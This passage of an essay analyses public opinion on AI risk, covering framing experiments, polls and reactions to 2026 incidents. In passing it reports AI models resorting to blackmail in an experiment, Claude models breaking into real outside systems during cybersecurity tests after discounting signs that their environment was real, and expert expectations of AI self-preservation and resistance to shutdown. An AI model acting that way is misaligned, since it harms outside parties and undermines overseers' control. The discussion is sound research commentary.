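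The experiment covered only one reading session, and Hou and colleagues point out that years of hearing AI described in human terms might have an effect that half an hour does not. Everyone in the neutral group had presumably heard such descriptions many times before, so the experiment measured the effect of a little more exposure.

### Texts that warn of danger

Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people articles that warned of catastrophe: an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to speak about the dangers, and Anthropic's account of the experiment in which models resorted to blackmail. Afterwards, they rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, with a Bayes factor of 37. The result on loss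 of control was inconclusive.

For this group, the researchers compared answers only before and after reading, and the questions on loss of control were different each time. Beforehand, one question was whether AI can influence people's opinions, which is easy to accept. Afterwards, one was whether humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in all five groups, probably because the later statements were stronger:

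| Articles | Change in agreement about loss of control |
|---|---|
| Warnings of catastrophe | −0.14 |
| Language models, human-like | −0.29 |
| Language models, neutral | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, neutral | −0.69 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | −0.75 |

Agreement fell least among people who read the warnings. Since the researchers assigned the articles at random, this suggests that the warnings did make people more worried about losing control, and that the change of questions hid this effect. Hou and colleagues did not test this comparison, so the conclusion is tentative. Comparing the groups also strengthens the other two findings, because confidence in safety testing and views of AI's effect on society both rose slightly in the other four groups.

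Participants described in their own words a conversation between a person and a chatbot. The paper reports "strong evidence" that they used more human-like language after reading the warnings, but the Bayes factor was 2.67, which is inconclusive by the paper's own standard.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with a much larger sample, 10,800 people in total, and a control group that saw no headlines. Other participants saw five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. In two of the experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing a catastrophe, and the headlines raised the ratings by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. So a few headlines can make an AI catastrophe seem more plausible. In every group, though, people thought AI was more likely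 to cause immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than to threaten humanity.

If people have a limited supply of worry, as Agar and Vilaça suggest, the headlines should have reduced concern about AI's immediate harms. In one experiment, people who saw the headlines did expect immediate harms to be less serious, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But the result was borderline once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run, and it did not appear again in the next, larger experiment. Together, the results are some evidence against a limited supply of worry, though concern about AI might still compete with concern about the climate.

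A longer and more personal warning may have a stronger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and debate at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those with little prior knowledge, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. There was no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to attend and was already far more worried than the public. Attendees may also have given the answers they thought the speaker wanted.

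Warnings can therefore change people's views of AI quickly, but these studies can't show that describing AI as a hostile agent causes the change. The articles and the talk also contained predictions of enormous harm and the opinions of experts. An equally alarming article about an engineered virus, or about an AI disaster that nobody intended, might have changed people's views just as much.

### An AI that turns against people

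None of these experiments compared an AI trying to harm people with an impersonal hazard that did the same damage. Corion was independent but not hostile to anyone, and describing a language model as "thinking" does not imply that it wants anything dangerous. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that human-like descriptions may make imagined AI agents more vivid, but adds that researchers still need to test whether this contributes to fear of AI.

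The result of such a test is hard to predict. People judge harm more severely when a human intended it, but they may not take a machine's hatred as seriously as a person's.

A good experiment would describe a blackout that cuts power to a city for a week. One group would read that an AI cut the power so that its operators couldn't shut it down, and had hidden the plan from them. A second group would read that a software fault in the AI caused the blackout, and a third that a storm caused it. Participants would then say how worried they were about another blackout, and how much extra they would pay on their electricity bills to prevent one. The researchers would have to give every group the same probability of another blackout, because participants could otherwise reasonably expect a scheming AI to try again.

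The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. If an AI's hostile intent mattered as much as deliberateness did in Sweetman and McManus's study of minor human offences (*d* = 0.56), about 50 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If it mattered only as much as Corion's autonomy did in the largest experiment, each group would need about 1,300 people for the same chance. Online surveys of that size are now routine.

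## Surveys of public concern about AI before and after the 2026 incidents

By late 2026, far more Americans were worried about AI than enthusiastic about it. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative views than positive ones in each. In Pew's survey, 52% said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 9% said the reverse. The size of the gap depends partly on the answers offered. Pew included a middle option, which 37% chose, and Roser notes that fewer people report a positive view when they have that option.

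Most of this concern does not amount to fear. At the start of April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans to pick every word that described how they felt about advances in AI. Of those, 54% picked "cautious" and 47% "concerned", but only 23% picked "scared", the same share as picked "hopeful". This partly supports Sam Harris's complaint that people can hear about the danger without feeling afraid.

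The share of Americans who are angry about AI has grown, though, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). Half described themselves as worried, but anger is closer to what Gilbert meant by the reaction to a moral offence. These figures don't show whom people are angry with, but AI companies are a likely target. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies.

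### Which dangers worry people

Extinction comes well below more familiar harms. YouGov's April survey included a list of possible results of AI and a separate question about the end of the human race:

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading fake video and audio | 63% | 18% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 23% |
| Loss of personal privacy | 54% | 27% |
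| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 31% |
| Harmful weapons | 44% | 28% |
| Help for criminals | 39% | 30% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 27% |

People give similar answers about technology in general. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*, 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy, while 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race.

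One likely reason is that people think extinction is improbable. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 American voters to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 dangers from AI. They thought existential dangers, such as the collapse of civilisation, were much less likely than economic and ethical ones, but more severe. It makes sense to worry less about an unlikely danger, but only up to a point if it could kill everyone.

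In the second row of the table, on gradual disempowerment, 57% of people were very concerned about a decline in human oversight of decisions, about three times as many as were very concerned about extinction. 49% were very concerned that people would become more dependent on technology. These results are surprising because gradual disempowerment has no enemy and no sudden event, so on Gilbert's theory it should cause very little alarm. The respondents may have been thinking of a computer rejecting a loan application rather than humanity permanently losing control of its future. Still, people seem able to worry about losing control to machines that aren't hostile to them.

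People are also more likely to expect AI to harm others than to harm them personally. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a national survey from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Of those surveyed, 69.2% agreed that AI may harm future generations, 64.5% that it may harm people in the United States, and 50.7% that it may harm them personally. The sense of threat was already common then, and it had grown by the time the researchers repeated the survey in 2023.

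In 2026, more people still expected AI to harm society than to harm them personally. In YouGov's April survey, 46% expected AI to have negative effects on society, and 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. In a Fox News poll reported that month (Balara, 2026), 56% of voters thought AI hurt job creation and 21% thought it helped, but voters were almost evenly divided on its effect on their own lives (30% to 26%).

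In the YouGov survey, 64% thought AI would reduce the number of American jobs, but only 14% of employed people were very concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay. This gap looks like psychological distance, but it could also reflect an accurate forecast. If AI eliminated a tenth of all jobs, nine workers in ten would still keep theirs.

### People with AI, or AI on its own

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Gilbert's theory would predict this, since people who attack with AI have almost all of his four features. The result would be the same if people simply thought misuse was more likely.

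Gruetzemacher and colleagues found something similar when they compared voters with 120 AI experts. Voters rated most dangers as more likely and more severe than the experts did, and the difference in severity was especially large for misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons. Thinking of a terrorist may make the damage seem greater, as intent did in the experiments on harm magnification. But voters may also know less than experts about how hard such weapons are to make. The researchers leave open whether voters exaggerate the danger or experts understate it.

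Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose the greater concern, so people outside the 33% who chose autonomous AI may still worry about it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, reports that most Americans, when asked directly, say they worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

### AI and climate change side by side

If an agent with its own goals were enough to cause alarm, people should rate AI above climate change when they see both on one list. YouGov (2025) offered 1,128 Americans such a list in August 2025 and asked them to pick up to three of the likeliest causes of human extinction. The top five were:

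| Cause | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 56% | 53% | 55% |
| Climate change | 34% | 56% | 33% | 12% |
| A pandemic | 26% | 35% | 24% | 19% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% | 19% | 22% | 25% |
| Robots or AI | 16% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Twice as many people picked climate change as picked AI. Nuclear war, which would involve human enemies, came first, but people also picked pandemics and asteroids more often than AI, and neither has any intentions. Within each party, more people picked an asteroid than AI. Republicans picked AI more often than climate change, but the survey included only 286 of them, so the six-point gap could easily be chance.

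The survey has two main limits as a test of Gilbert's argument. It measured what respondents thought was likely, but people may dread something they don't expect. It also took place a year before the 2026 incidents, when there was less evidence that AI systems would act against their makers' wishes.

Asking people to choose three dangers also makes AI look less worrying than asking about each danger separately, because a person can think AI is dangerous and still not choose it. In an earlier YouGov poll, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 70% thought the same of nuclear weapons.

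In the earlier poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. This is evidence against the idea that harmless everyday use makes people complacent. But frequent users may differ in other ways, such as being younger or following AI news more closely. The Rutgers survey also didn't find this gap, since 48% of daily users were worried about AI, about the same as everyone else.

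### Worry without priority

Most people who believe AI could end humanity do not consider it an important political issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. In the survey, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity go extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of those who thought extinction was likely, more than nine in ten (25% of all voters surveyed) left AI out of their top two.

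That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and named AI as one of their top two issues, or roughly a third of the 6% who named it. Voters who named AI were therefore only slightly more likely than other voters to expect extinction, although rounding makes this estimate rough. Most of them were presumably worried about something else, such as jobs.

The title of Jain's article, in which these voters "don't care", is too strong. Somebody who can't afford the rent has a good reason to name inflation instead. Some of the 27% may have meant that extinction was likely in some distant century. But if they meant it in the ordinary sense, it is hard to see how inflation could matter more.

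AI was still not a leading issue for voters after the incidents. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found in late October that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. An AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) also reported record concern about prices in October. AI resembles climate change, which also worries many people but rarely decides their votes.

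Support for regulation is much higher. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports similar views and adds that Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI. In the same AP-NORC poll, which Labow describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

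Public support for stopping AI development depends on the options a survey offers. In 2023, 63% of respondents to a survey by Anthis and colleagues supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development in 2026, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. The difference probably doesn't reflect a decline in concern, because people agree to a ban more readily when they aren't offered a milder alternative.

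None of these questions measures willingness to pay. Safety standards seem to cost only the companies money, although slower development might mean that respondents wait longer for new medicines or cheaper services. Climate polls suggest that a personal cost greatly reduces support, because most people want more government action but few accept even a small monthly charge. A pollster could test support for AI safety in the same way, by asking whether people would pay $1 or $10 a month for independent inspections.

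People do object to AI when its harms are visible and local. EconoTimes also reports a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. They were objecting to a building, and presumably to its noise and its effect on electricity bills, more than to a machine with goals of its own.

### How experts compare

Experts tend to be less worried than the public. In the study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, voters rated existential risks as more likely than the experts did, and were keener to slow AI down. The experts had all published at leading machine learning conferences, but just 120 of the 8,000 emailed took part (1.5%), so they may not be typical.

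Experts' views also differ according to whether they see AI as an agent or a tool. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of beliefs. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

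Among respondents, 37% agreed that future AIs would be tools without their own goals, while 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge. About 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many people who doubted parts of the argument still thought the problem deserved attention.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar link between agency and worry among the public, where people who thought AI was autonomous saw it as a greater threat. An AI that pursues its own goals and resists being switched off would be more dangerous than one that does neither, so experts who expect such an AI have a good reason to worry more. The survey doesn't show whether their worry comes from this reasoning or from an instinctive reaction to an enemy.

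Field found that the least concerned experts also knew the least about AI safety. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Learning the argument may persuade people, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about it. It is hard to tell how much each explains the result, because only about a tenth of those contacted replied and most of the ten or so safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

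Selection bias is an even bigger problem with the audience at the Harvard debate in March 2026, so the audience's high estimates of the danger are a poor guide to what experts or the public think.

### The incidents of July to September 2026

In the summer of 2026, the public saw a small example of the behaviour that researchers had warned about. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. CNN and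 The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

The 2026 incidents come close to a natural test of Gilbert's theory. Before them, the threat of an AI takeover involved an agent but was neither present nor sudden. In the incidents, an AI agent acted in the real world without warning. If the lack of those two features had kept alarm about autonomous AI low, it should have risen sharply afterward.

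The test is weaker than it first appears. No one was visibly hurt. The models were also carrying out tasks people had given them, so they were more like overzealous employees than enemies. And the news came out in a series of disclosures over six weeks, so people did not all hear it on the same day.

Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, which is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. In March, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, 53% did. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so concern on this question did not visibly rise after the incidents.

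However, the question is about people's own daily lives, so it is a poor measure of alarm about rogue AI. Someone who read that a model had broken into a company's computers might become much more worried about the future without expecting their own daily life to change.

Quinnipiac's September poll also found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. This doesn't show that concern rose from the 45% in YouGov's April survey who were concerned about AI ending the human race, because the questions were different. YouGov asked whether AI *will* cause the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether it *could potentially* threaten human survival, which is easier to accept.

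YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, and 18% chose it, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Leaving out the undecided raises YouGov's figure from 45% to about 54% and Quinnipiac's to about 74%. The remaining gap is 20 points, and these figures cannot show how much of it comes from the wording and how much from the events of the summer.

Other September polls point to widespread concern. About two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll from 18 to 21 September, and its title suggests that concern had recently grown. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in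 Britain in the same month.

Concern about extinction was rising well before the incidents. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a YouGov survey from late 2024 in which 36% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. By April 2026, the figure was 45%. Each survey had about 1,100 participants, and the margin of error for the difference between them is roughly five points, so the nine-point rise is probably real. A higher figure in September could therefore be a continuation of that trend.

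Concern has also grown much more among liberals than among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In YouGov's poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

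An inherited alarm at hostile agents can't explain this split, just as it can't explain the differences between Europe and the United States. Some conservatives may not have heard about the incidents, or may have distrusted whoever told them. Either way, concern about AI has begun to divide along political lines, as concern about climate change did, even though AI risk, unlike climate change, involves a hostile agent.

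### What else changed at the same time

Even a sharp rise in September would be hard to attribute to the incidents, because several other things happened around the same time. Most obviously, the leaders of AI companies were issuing warnings. Axios reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. The Express Tribune and YouGov's British article both connect their polls to such warnings. People may have been reacting to the incidents, to the warnings, or to warnings that the incidents made more effective.

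Fears about jobs were growing too. Saad (2026) found in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Gallup also reported that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. People anxious about work may answer other questions about AI more gloomily, including questions about extinction.

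These fears were also rising before the first disclosure. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) describes growing concern in Pew's June survey. The day before Anthropic's first disclosure, Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported that nearly four in ten Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Only 27% trusted businesses to use it responsibly.

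The midterm election campaign and the war in Iran competed with AI for attention, which might explain why AI stayed low among voters' priorities even if the incidents alarmed people.

Better data could separate some of these causes. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run figures on attitudes to AI are rare and that most surveys provide only a snapshot. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) provides a promising baseline. It put the same core questions to about 1,300 people in February and March and to a similar number in June and July. Repeating the questions after September would show how much views had changed, and the two earlier waves would show how fast they were already changing. A survey already under way when the news broke would be better still, because researchers could compare people who answered just before a disclosure with people who answered just after it, when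 little else had had time to change.

### Governments and companies

Governments and companies reacted more visibly than voters did. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In the United States, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). They had already signed voluntary commitments with President Trump in late September.

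These reactions don't necessarily show that officials and executives were more alarmed than the public. Regulators have a duty to investigate possible breaches of the law, whether or not they are alarmed. Companies may have wanted to get ahead of stricter rules. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's later proposals for legislation as "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would shape the rules for its own benefit. The American commitments were voluntary and came during a wider debate about AI, so the incidents may not have been the main reason for them.

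Still, governments began to act while most voters were thinking about prices. This counts against the unstated premise of Gilbert's essay, that government action follows public alarm. Similarly, a small number of scientists, diplomats and companies settled most of the Montreal Protocol. When few people rank a danger first, the beliefs of regulators and executives may matter more than public fear, at least until someone has to ask voters to pay.
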